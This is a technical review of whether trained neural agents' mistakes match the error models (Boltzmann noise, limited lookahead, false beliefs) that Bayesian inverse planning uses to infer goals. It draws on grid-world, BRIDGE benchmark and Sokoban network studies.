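# Do the mistakes of trained neural agents fit the error models used to infer goals?

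## Inferring goals from behaviour that contains mistakes

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals from its actions. An observer lists goals the agent might have, works out how a planner with each goal would have acted, and gives the most weight to the goals whose planners would have acted as the agent did. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people infer intentions from one another's movements. Computer scientists have since applied it to machines meant to help people, because a robot that can tell what its user is trying to do can help without waiting for instructions.

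Agents make mistakes. Someone who has locked himself out of his house did not want to stand on the doorstep, but an observer who reads every action as a sign of intent would conclude that he did. Inverse planning therefore needs an error model, which is a rule for how an agent with a given goal comes to act badly, as well as a list of goals. Researchers designed the usual error models for people, or for programs that plan by explicit search. Many of the agents whose goals somebody might now want to infer are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights that training has gradually adjusted. These networks may not err the way a hurried person or a truncated search does. If they don't, an observer who assumes they do can infer the wrong goal with great confidence.

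### Goals, actions and Bayes' rule

The theory describes the agent's world as a set of states. A state s includes everything that affects what happens next, such as a walker's position in a maze and the keys in her pocket. In each state the agent takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), which may be negative, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. If every step in a maze has a reward of −1, entering a dead end gives the same immediate reward as entering the right corridor, but its Q-value is lower by the number of steps the detour adds.

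A goal g fixes the rewards and therefore the Q-values, which become Q(s, a; g). Inverse planning then applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(actions | g) × P(g)

The prior, P(g), is how plausible goal g is before the agent acts. The likelihood, P(actions | g), is the probability that an agent with goal g would take the observed actions. This likelihood is the error model in mathematical form. Without an error model, the likelihood of a goal would drop to zero at the first action that fails to serve it, so a single mistake would rule out the true goal.

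Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to Bayesian inverse planning, and the two terms are sometimes used interchangeably. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations, makes the usual distinction. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning also models the planner, including its limits, and inverts that model to infer goals from behaviour. An observer who models the planner can estimate features such as how far ahead it looks, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that reward learning alone generally cannot recover these.

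### Random noise

The standard error model treats mistakes as random, with costly ones rarer than cheap ones. It goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; g))

The sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent. The parameter β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it picks at random, and at large β it nearly always picks the best action. Only differences in Q matter, because the odds of one action against another are exp(β × the difference between their Q-values). With β = 1 and two options whose Q-values differ by 2, the odds against the worse one are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the agent takes it with probability 0.12.

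Part of the formula's appeal is that it requires few assumptions. As Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, it gives the policy that reaches a given level of reward while staying as random as possible. But two of its assumptions matter a great deal later in this report. The first is that the noise in each action is independent, so once the goal and β are fixed, one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The second is that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much reward it loses, not on how hard it was to avoid.

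Jacob and colleagues illustrate the second commitment with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. In a maze where both are easy to find, it goes to the orange star. In another maze, where the route to the orange star is equally long but harder to work out, it settles for the blue one. The Q-values are the same in both mazes, so a Boltzmann observer must predict the same behaviour in both, whatever the value of β.

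*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the goals that people and a Boltzmann observer infer when an agent makes a planning mistake. The agent moves through a grid in which coloured gems lie behind doors, and each key can be used only once. In one sequence the agent is after the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its key on the nearer door instead of first collecting the other two keys, then walks up to the second door and is stuck. People who watched the sequence named the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get it. At the same step, the Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of a yellow gem, the only one still within reach without a key. It did so because its Q-values presuppose exhaustive planning, and an agent that had planned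 the whole route to the red gem would not have wasted the key.

Across 16 such sequences, a model that combined limited planning with occasional slips in execution had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 people. On the sequences that contained only slips (a few false steps, quickly corrected), a plain noise model did slightly better, so random noise describes some errors fairly well. However, Alanqary and colleagues measured how well each model matches the guesses of human onlookers, on sequences they had designed to look like particular kinds of mistake. Their study is therefore evidence about how people explain errors, and it does not test whether agents err in those ways.

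### Limited lookahead

Limited-lookahead error models assume that the agent plans correctly, but only a few steps ahead or for a limited amount of computation. For example, a chess player in a hurry makes mistakes because she stops looking too early, not because she evaluates every line to the end and then chooses at random.

The latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues makes the limit a hidden ("latent") quantity to estimate along with the goal. Write k for the budget, the length of time for which the agent's planning procedure runs before it has to act. The observer cannot see k and so sums over its possible values:

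P(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | η) × P(a | s, R, k)

The parameter η describes how often this agent has a small or a large budget. The observer then looks for the rewards R and the η that make the observed actions most probable. Running the planner separately for every budget k would be very slow, so Jacob and colleagues use only anytime algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A run with budget 20 produces the answers for budgets 1 to 19 along the way, so all twenty take about as much computation as the last one alone.

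Jacob and colleagues tried the model on three kinds of data. The first was a maze with five exits of different value and simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves in new positions. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its fitted β hardly differed between the agent that looked one move ahead and the one that looked twenty. However, the simulated agents followed the same model that Jacob and colleagues then fitted to them, which they describe as a check under ideal conditions. They attribute the remaining wrong predictions to errors in the inferred values of the exits, and those values are the goal being inferred.

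The budget model's advantage is smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a colour and the other has to pick it out (46,994 rounds), the budget was the number of steps of "what will she think I mean?" reasoning a player does. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the noise model. When they grouped by difficulty, it did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In human chess, where the budget was the number of positions a tree search visits, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves. A search with a tunable amount of exploration instead of a tunable length predicted 43.77%, and a network that imitated human moves without any search predicted 42.06%.

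The fitted budgets are more informative than these small margins. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time on the clock, as they should if they measure how long people think. But the chess experiment took the goal of winning as given, so it tested predictions and parameters, not goal inference.

A second version of the idea has the agent interrupt its search, act on what it has, and search again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their agent draws a budget at random, namely the number of states it will examine. It then runs a noisy form of A*, a classic search algorithm that at each step expands the state with the lowest estimated total cost. The noise comes in at the choice of which state to expand:

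P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) / γ), with f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is. When the search budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan, and it searches again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unforeseen happens. This resembles Boltzmann's formula, but the randomness is in the planning, so a single bad draw can produce a series of consistent but misguided steps.

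Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer goals with an algorithm they call sequential inverse plan search. It keeps a population of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. With each new observation, it extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the observation. The algorithm does not need a complete solution for every possible goal in advance, which is a major advantage in large domains.

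They tested inverse plan search on four planning problems: a taxi that fetches passengers, the world of doors and gems, a block-stacking game with words as goals, and a simulated cyberattack with 20 possible aims and around 10³⁰ states. The method beat a Boltzmann observer in three of the four, but mostly because the Boltzmann observer's calculations did not converge in the time allowed. Results were mixed against a version of that observer that was given the full trajectories in advance to make its calculations tractable. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, inverse plan search ranked the true goal first in 74% of the gem problems and 87% of the cyberattacks, compared with 80% and 100% for the privileged Boltzmann observer. Much of the gain is therefore in speed. The benefit of the better error model is clearer on flawed trajectories. In a pilot with eight people and ten trajectories,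 six of which went wrong in some way, the method's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement and the Boltzmann observer's at 0.51. After an agent had visibly turned back to fetch another key, the Boltzmann observer still favoured the goal that the turn had ruled out, because under random noise an agent is quite likely to undo its own steps.

The runs in the same paper most relevant to neural networks are those where the subject's mistakes differ from the ones the observer assumes. In the gem world, the method identified the right gem 73% of the time when the assumptions were correct and 58% of the time when the subjects were Boltzmann-rational agents; guessing would give 33%. Accuracy stayed high, at 79%, on 150 trajectories from five people. The worst result came in the block-stacking game, where accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a cruder rule of thumb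 for distance than the observer assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reasonably attribute part of this drop to behaviour so erratic that any observer would struggle, but a rule of thumb about how promising a situation looks is also the part of their model most like what a neural network learns.

### False beliefs

Some agents plan correctly but from false beliefs about the world. For example, a man might walk to the kitchen cupboard for biscuits because he doesn't know that his daughter finished them yesterday. In the false-belief model, the agent's mistake lies in its beliefs about either the state (where the biscuits are) or the dynamics (what happens when you brake on ice).

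For beliefs about the state the change to the formula is small. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes the policy as

P(a | b, g) ∝ exp(−β C(b, a; g))

where b is the state that the agent believes in and C is the estimated cost of the best plan for g that starts there with action a. It is Boltzmann's rule with belief in the place of fact. The observer now has two unknowns and infers them together, so a walk to the empty cupboard supports "wants biscuits and thinks they are there" as a single package. In the fuller version, which *AutoToM* (2025) uses in a system that assembles such models automatically, the agent receives partial glimpses of the true state, updates its belief after each, and acts on the belief.

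Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) took on false beliefs about dynamics in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* Their agent also acts with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), but its Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, γ discounts the future, and T is the agent's own idea of which state follows which action. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the real dynamics and solves for the rewards R. Reddy and colleagues turn this round. They have people perform tasks whose rewards are known, solve for T, and only then use the fitted T to infer what someone wants in a new task.

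The order matters because the actions alone leave too much open. Given only one task, the fit could always conclude that the user expects every action to lead straight to the target, whatever he does, and this explains his behaviour perfectly and uselessly. Reddy and colleagues get round it by using several tasks, which a single T has to fit all at once, and by assuming that the user's idea of an action's effect matches the real effect of some action or other. They found that with unknown rewards the problem usually becomes too hard. In their simulations a rival method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than chance and much worse than theirs. (There are also proofs that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, and a later section deals with them.)

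In simulations, the method recovered users' badly mistaken beliefs in both a grid world and a two-dimensional navigation task, and in the grid world it also recovered their rewards. Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. According to the fitted model, they expected the game to run more slowly than it does. The researchers then added a program that replaced each of the player's actions with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players landed more often and crashed less, and their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is suggestive, but the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is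 easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity.

Inverse rational control handles the case where the agent sees only part of the world and is wrong about how the rest works. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, model an animal that moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears. A coloured light hints at whether food is there. The animal keeps a running probability b that each box is full, and its policy is

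P(a | b) ∝ exp(Q(b, a) / τ)

with τ as a small amount of noise. Its knowledge of the task's structure is right and its numbers are wrong: in the test, food really appeared in the first box at a rate of 0.15 per time step and the simulated animal took the rate to be 0.2. From 5,000 time steps the method recovered the animal's assumptions and its private costs approximately. The way in which it missed is instructive. The fitted animal was more optimistic about food than the true one, and the fit made up for this with a higher cost of pressing the button that opens a box. An agent that expects little and one that finds the effort tiresome both press seldom. When Wu and colleagues simulated the fitted animal, it chose its actions about as often as the original did and waited about as long between them. A false belief had partly traded places with a preference, and the behaviour hardly showed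 it.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended the method to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. The task, which neuroscientists also give to animals in virtual reality, is to steer towards a "firefly" that blinks once and vanishes, judging speed only from the flow of the ground's texture. The method closely recovered a simulated agent's internal parameters from about 500 pursuits. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* presents a related method for people who follow a moving target with a cursor. It estimates a person's perceptual uncertainty, aversion to effort and variability of movement, together with how their internal model differs from the real experiment.

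The families overlap more than their formulas suggest. Reddy and colleagues remark that someone may know the true dynamics but plan with simpler ones because the true ones are too much work. The resulting behaviour would fit a false belief, even though it comes from limited computation.

### Three wrong turns at one junction

A constructed example shows how much the inferred goal can depend on the choice of error model. A corridor ends in a junction, with goal A to the left and goal B to the right. A turn the wrong way reduces the agent's reward by 2 units. The agent's goal is A, but an observer sees it reach the junction three times and turn right each time. The observer initially considers A and B equally likely and assumes that β is 1.

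Suppose first that errors are independent noise. An agent that wants B turns right with probability 0.88, and an agent that wants A does so with probability 0.12, so each right turn favours B by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Three right turns favour B by e⁶, or about 403 to 1, which leaves A, the true goal, with a probability of about 0.25%.

Now suppose there is a prior chance of 0.2 that the agent mistakes this junction for its mirror image, and that any such confusion lasts through all three visits. An agent that wants A can then turn right three times either because it is confused and acts well on its mistaken belief, or because it recognises the junction and slips three times. With the probabilities rounded to three places, the total is 0.2 × 0.881³ + 0.8 × 0.119³, or about 0.138. For an agent that wants B, with the same chance of confusion, it is 0.8 × 0.881³ + 0.2 × 0.119³, or about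 0.547. The odds in favour of B are about 4 to 1, which leaves A with a probability of 20%.

The two calculations use the same goals, costs and β, and differ only in that the mirror model allows three errors to have one cause. The gap widens with more visits. After ten right turns, the noise model gives odds of nearly 500 million to 1, while the mirror model stays at 4 to 1, because a persistent confusion explains the tenth error as easily as the first. Much of this difference depends on the confusion being persistent. If the agent had a fresh 20% chance of confusion at every visit, three right turns would favour B by about 19 to 1. The 20% figure is invented, but even a 1% chance of lasting confusion gives odds of about 80 to 1 after three right turns, compared with 403 to 1 under the noise model.

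The observer could be equally cautious by lowering β to about 0.23, which gives odds of 4 to 1 after three right turns. But an agent with that β would take the wrong turn 39% of the time at every junction where that turn is 2 units worse, whereas an agent that only confuses one junction with its mirror image would make far fewer mistakes elsewhere. Under the mirror model, though, even if the agent did want B, the odds would never exceed 4 to 1 however long the observer watched this junction, and he would have to follow the agent somewhere else to learn more.

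### Why a trained network is a different kind of subject

All three families of error model assume a planner whose choices are degraded by noise, limited time or wrong information. A trained network may contain no planner. In the simplest case it is an amortized policy, which maps an observation directly to an action through a fixed sequence of operations, because the computation that planning requires was done during training. Some networks do appear to do something like planning internally, and some work with an explicit search program, so researchers have to check for a planner in each case. When there is none, the network's errors depend on what the training data contained, what the inputs let the network distinguish, and how closely its weights approximate a good policy.

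Many networks end in a layer that turns action scores into probabilities with the same exponential rule as Boltzmann rationality, but those scores may differ from the true Q-values. If the network scores the wrong action highest, the mistake is in the scores, and sampling from the probabilities only makes it less consistent. If a network without memory always takes its highest-scoring action, it will repeat the mistake whenever it receives the same observation, so its mistakes are not independent noise.

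Trained neural agents make six main kinds of error. Approximation error arises because a network of finite size, after finite training, gets its scores only roughly right. Thin coverage makes a network perform poorly in situations that were rare in training, even ones that a planner would find trivial. In perceptual aliasing, two situations that call for different actions look the same to the agent because its inputs or internal encoding omit what distinguishes them. A shortcut is a cue that correlated with the right action in training but does not cause success, so a network that relies on it fails when the correlation no longer holds. A network that learned by imitation reproduces its teachers' mistakes along with their skill. Over a long task, a network can also lose or misuse earlier information, and so repeat or skip a step.

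Several of these errors resemble false beliefs, and an observer can often describe them that way, for example by saying that the agent acts *as if* the junction were reversed. But a planner's belief affects all its decisions, while a network's error may be confined to one kind of decision or one appearance of the screen. Similarly, a model with a single depth of lookahead fits an agent that fails more often as the necessary plan gets longer, but a network might handle a long manoeuvre that was common in training and miss a short one that was rare.

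Kwon and colleagues needed to know what a rational agent would do under each possible set of beliefs, so they trained a neural network by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with reward as the only guide) and used its actions as the standard of rationality. Any approximation error in that network would count as rational behaviour, and their simulated test could not easily expose the error if the simulated subject shared it. This may be harmless for their purpose, the study of animals, but it makes a successful recovery of parameters weak evidence about the errors that networks themselves make.

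In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind derive limits on how well an AI agent's past behaviour can predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that a world model guides the agent. This assumption is uncertain for a trained network, and the limits apply even where it holds.

### Four tests of an error model

An error model has to predict behaviour well, but predictive accuracy alone is not enough to choose one. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, explains why in an AI Alignment Forum post about machines that learn human preferences. A perfect predictor of a person reproduces the person's errors too, and its accuracy doesn't show which parts of the behaviour were errors. The error model makes that distinction, which is why he calls it "the main affair". At the junction, for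 example, "wants B" and "wants A but sees the junction reversed" predict the same right turns. The following sections apply the same four tests to every case.

An error model should predict actions it has not seen better than plain noise does. A Boltzmann model with a well-chosen β already predicts fairly well, and a model with more parameters will always fit old data better. In the mazes of Jacob and colleagues, the lookahead model predicted actions much better than noise did, but in their colour game it did only about as well.

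The fitted parameters should hold across situations. If an agent looks five moves ahead in one set of mazes, it should look about five moves ahead in another set of the same kind. If the number changes, there should be a reason. For example, chess players with more time on the clock have larger planning budgets. If β is 0.23 at one junction and 3 at the next, it only summarises how often the agent went wrong at each.

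The model should also predict how the agent responds to interventions. Error models that fit everything observed so far equally well can make very different predictions about what happens when the input changes, the agent gets more time or a belief is corrected. Suppose an experimenter puts up a sign at the junction that makes it impossible to confuse with its mirror image. If confusion was the cause, an agent that wants A will now turn left 88% of the time. If the agent wanted B, it will keep turning right. Networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of test because an experimenter can restart one from the same point as often as she likes, alter a single feature of its input, or change its internal activity.

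Finally, inference with the error model should recover a goal known in advance, since that is the purpose of inverse planning. The existing evidence that it can comes largely from easy cases, because the artificial subjects in the experiments above, except in the mismatched runs of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, erred in just the way that the inference assumed. Trained networks are harder to test because the experimenter knows which reward she trained the network on, but the network may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with that reward in training. The test is clearest where independent evidence establishes the goal, for instance where the network takes its goal as an input and reliably goes somewhere else when the experimenter changes it.

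## Benchmark agents and short lookahead

Deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) works very well in some environments and fails in others that look no harder. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) propose that the difference depends on how far ahead an agent would have to look. Their paper provides the broadest evidence that a limited-lookahead error model might describe trained networks.

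Laidlaw and colleagues assembled a dataset called BRIDGE, made up of 155 environments from three widely used benchmark collections. It contains 67 shortened Atari video games, 55 levels from Procgen (simple games with computer-generated levels) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent crosses a small grid, often with keys and doors on the way. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. Every environment is deterministic, so the same actions always have the same result. For each environment, a program went through every state the agent could reach, up to tens of millions, and recorded what every action did there. The researchers could therefore calculate exact Q-values and know for certain which actions are mistakes.

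### Planning as if the rest were random

The random policy's Q-function gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts at random until the episode ends, whereas an ordinary Q-value assumes perfect play after the action. An agent that acts greedily on the random policy's Q-function always takes the action with the highest value. It plays optimally in 104 of the 155 environments.

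This is because random play can be a good guide to which action is better even when it is a very poor guide to how much reward a good player will get. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and a step forward improves its chances even if it moves at random afterwards.

Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm around this observation, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, a search depth k and a number of trials m, and it settles the actions of an episode one at a time:

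1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the current step. If the agent has A actions to choose from, there are Aᵏ sequences.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. Each repeats the actions already settled, then follows the sequence, then plays at random to the end.
3. Average the total reward of those m episodes.
4. Settle on the first action of the best sequence, move to the next step and start again.

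An episode of T steps needs T rounds of this, and each round plays Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, so the whole procedure takes T²Aᵏm steps. The effective horizon H expresses that cost as a depth of search:

H = minₖ (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest number of trials with which GORP, at depth k, finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The total sampling required is T² × A^H. With nine actions, a search of depth 1 that needs 81 trials per action gives H = 1 + 2 = 3, so it takes as much sampling as trying every three-step sequence once.

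The number of trials matters because the best action may have only a slightly higher value under random play than the others. Suppose a single sequence of T actions earns a reward and all others earn nothing. The first action of that sequence has the highest value under random play, but random play completes the sequence so rarely that H is about as long as the episode. If every right action earns a point, H is short, even when the agent receives all its points at the end. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most about 10. A game of that length with three actions could take about 10²⁵ steps to solve in the worst case, but two standard training algorithms each solved Freeway's first 50 steps in under 1.5 million.

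### Where PPO succeeds

Those two algorithms are PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected, and DQN (deep Q-network), which trains a network to predict Q-values. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both for 5 million steps in every environment. The table shows PPO's results.

| Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not | Total |
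|---|---|---|---|
| is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

PPO succeeds in 77% of the environments in the first row and 29% of those in the second. An observer who predicted its success from the row alone would be right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for one who always predicted success. The effective horizon does better still, at 86%, and its predictions of how many steps PPO needs have a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual numbers. A rival measure, which counts how many steps an agent must search if it ignores all reward after the search, scores 75% and 0.69. The random continuation therefore seems to capture something about PPO that a search with a hard cut-off misses. (For DQN the two measures predict success about equally well, though the effective horizon is still better at predicting the number of steps.)

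Laidlaw and colleagues remark that in these environments modern algorithms seem to do little more than act greedily on the random policy's Q-values. That claim is stronger than the table supports. If PPO and the greedy rule both reach an optimal policy, their actions will mostly agree regardless of how each reached it, and an environment where random play is informative is probably easy for many other methods too.

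Some of the 104 cases also follow from the puzzles' reward structure. MiniGrid gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in time and nothing otherwise. In any such environment, random play has some chance of reaching the goal exactly when the goal is still within reach, so any action that keeps this chance above zero is optimal. This applies to all 33 MiniGrid puzzles. The greedy rule is optimal in 71 of the other 122 environments (58%).

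The Atari games are very short, and in most of them the agent chooses only two actions a second. The search depth needed tends to grow with the length of the game, though not steadily. In Pong, a depth of 1 is enough for 20 steps, but 30 steps require a depth of 6, 70 steps require 20, and 100 steps require 42. Yet PPO and DQN each solved the 30-step version in under 500,000 training steps, while GORP took more than 80 million. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learn to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to learn each moment of the game separately. If they are right, how well a network plays Pong depends on how similar its inputs are from one rally to the next, which a model with a single lookahead depth does not represent.

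### Adding chance

An agent can win a deterministic game by memorising a list of button presses. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) ruled this out in the same 155 environments by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still came within 5% of the best possible return.

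GORP works poorly in environments with randomness because it depends on returning to exactly the same state. SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning) replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that learns from examples to estimate the value of random play, and keeps the search shallow, with depths from 1 to 5. It solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 26 for GORP, 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. The number of training steps it needed correlated with PPO's at 0.83, compared with a correlation of 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

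The resemblance is striking, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers tuned SQIRL's depth and number of trials separately for each environment, which they acknowledge makes it less practical than PPO or DQN. SQIRL also contains a neural network, so some of its resemblance to PPO may come from the way networks generalise rather than from short lookahead.

A later paper, *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), proves a similar result for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. The random policy's Q-value is then the probability that a random continuation ends in a correct answer, and acting greedily on it is optimal. As in MiniGrid, a probability above zero means that success is still possible. The proof concerns optimal choices, so it doesn't show which mistakes a trained model makes.

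### The mistakes such an agent would make

GORP's planning rule can be turned into an error model. Let Q₁(s, a; g) be the value of action a to an agent with goal g if random play follows. Deeper values build on it one step at a time:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a; g) = R(s, a; g) + maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′; g)

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The likelihood of an action is Boltzmann's formula with Qₖ in place of Q:

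P(a | s, g, k) ∝ exp(β Qₖ(s, a; g))

An observer who doesn't know k can sum over its possible values, as in the budget model of Jacob and colleagues. When k reaches the end of the episode, Qₖ is the ordinary Q-value and the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality. This likelihood is extrapolated from the work of Laidlaw and colleagues, who were explaining why environments are easy or hard to learn, not inferring goals.

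One of the proofs uses an environment that shows what kind of mistake to expect. In a small version, an agent chooses among three actions at each of four steps. One of the first actions earns 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards, while one sequence of four actions earns 1. The agent should choose the sequence, but at k = 1 its first action is worth only 1/27, because random play gets the other three right once in 27 attempts. That action is worth 1/9 at k = 2 and 1/3 at k = 3, so only an agent that looks all four steps ahead turns down the 0.75.

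Suppose an observer sees an agent take the near prize and wants to know whether it values the distant prize at 1 and the near one at 0.75, or the other way round. He assumes that β is 10. Under Boltzmann rationality, the choice favours the agent valuing the near prize more by about 12 to 1. Under the lookahead model with k = 1, the choice is almost no evidence either way, because an agent with either set of values would take the near prize.

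More generally, the model predicts excessive caution. An agent with a small k avoids any place where random play would be disastrous, even if a competent player could pass through it safely. It might take a long detour around a narrow bridge over lava because an agent moving at random would fall off. It will do this every time it comes to the bridge, even though the detour may lose a lot of reward, because the chance of a mistake depends on how misleading random play is. The model also predicts aimless behaviour far from a goal that random play rarely reaches. All the actions there have nearly the same value, so a little noise makes the agent wander until it gets close. But a reward that is merely late should cause few mistakes, as long as random play still earns more of it after a good action than after a bad one.

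### From failed training to wrong actions

The BRIDGE results do not test these predictions, because they show whether and when PPO reaches an optimal policy but not which wrong actions an unsuccessful policy takes. A policy that makes one fatal mistake in a hundred steps and a policy that plays almost at random both count as failures.

The counts are some evidence against the simplest version of the model. PPO failed in 24 environments where an agent with k = 1 and no noise would play optimally. Noise might explain these failures, particularly where the returns from random play only slightly favor the best action. However, DQN solved two fifths of the environments where PPO failed. An environment requires the same depth of search for both algorithms, so either they produce agents with different depths of lookahead or some of PPO's failures have another cause.

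Random play may also be the wrong continuation to assume. A new network acts almost at random, so PPO at first learns how good each action is when random play follows. As the network improves, PPO learns how good each action is when the network's own, better play follows. An agent that stopped improving early might therefore make the mistakes described above, while one that stopped improving late would more likely misjudge situations in which it tends to play badly.

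Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid puzzles, for opening doors or getting closer to the goal. In other environments, they started PPO from a network that had already learned from human play or from similar levels. The effective horizon predicted how these changes to training would affect training time. This is evidence about learning, but an error model has to predict how a trained agent responds when its situation changes.

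Most of the materials for an action-by-action comparison already exist. BRIDGE contains enough to calculate Qₖ exactly for every state and k. In their experiments with pre-trained networks, Laidlaw and colleagues fed every state of an environment through a network and recorded the probability it gave to each action. An experimenter could do the same with PPO agents that failed, and with successful ones saved halfway through training. The versions of the environments with chance would be better for this, because the agent has to react to situations it didn't choose.

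The experimenter could then use the exact Q-values to identify each agent's mistakes, and fit several error models to half of the states: Boltzmann noise, a search with a hard cut-off, a search followed by random play, and a search followed by the agent's own earlier policy. She would test the models on the other half, scoring how well they predict which wrong action the agent takes as well as how often it errs. The most informative states are those where Qₖ and the ordinary Q-values give different best actions, because Boltzmann noise predicts that the agent will usually be right there and short lookahead predicts that it will usually be wrong.

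A further check is to train several networks in the same environment from different random starting weights. If short lookahead causes their mistakes, the networks should go wrong in the same places, because the rewards and layout determine where random play is misleading. Mistakes in different places for each network would more likely come from approximation error. The experimenter could also add a railing to the bridge, which makes stumbling harmless without changing the best route, and train new agents. If short lookahead kept the earlier agents from crossing, the new ones should cross.

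To test goal inference in a MiniGrid puzzle, a researcher could give each error model the recorded actions and a list of squares that might be the goal, then measure how much probability the model assigns to the square that earned the reward. The agents would need to have trained with the goal in different places and to head for it wherever it is.

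## A Sokoban network that walks in circles

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Unlike the benchmark studies, research on Sokoban has followed one kind of network move by move and looked at what happens inside it before each move.

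### The network and its plan

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The DRC has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. They wanted to see whether ordinary reinforcement learning would still lead a sufficiently flexible network to plan.

The DRC(3,3) version has three recurrent layers, which carry their internal numbers (the hidden state) from one moment to the next. It runs all three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence. The hidden state is laid out like the board, so each square of the warehouse has its own set of numbers in each layer.

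In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for about 2 billion steps. Each level had four boxes on an eight-by-eight floor. The network received a reward of −0.1 for every step, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking a box off a target, and 10 for finishing the level. After training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a set of medium-difficulty levels.

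To find out whether the network has a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read information from the hidden state. The most successful probe predicts, for each square, whether a box will later leave it and in which direction. On hard levels, it predicts box moves about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. This figure excludes the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

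A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the hidden state to make the probe read a different direction, and checked whether the next moves changed to match. The table gives the results for four probes. The F1 score measures accuracy, penalising both false predictions and missed ones. In the best-case column, the researchers tried every alternative and counted a success if any of them worked.

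| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of editing | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

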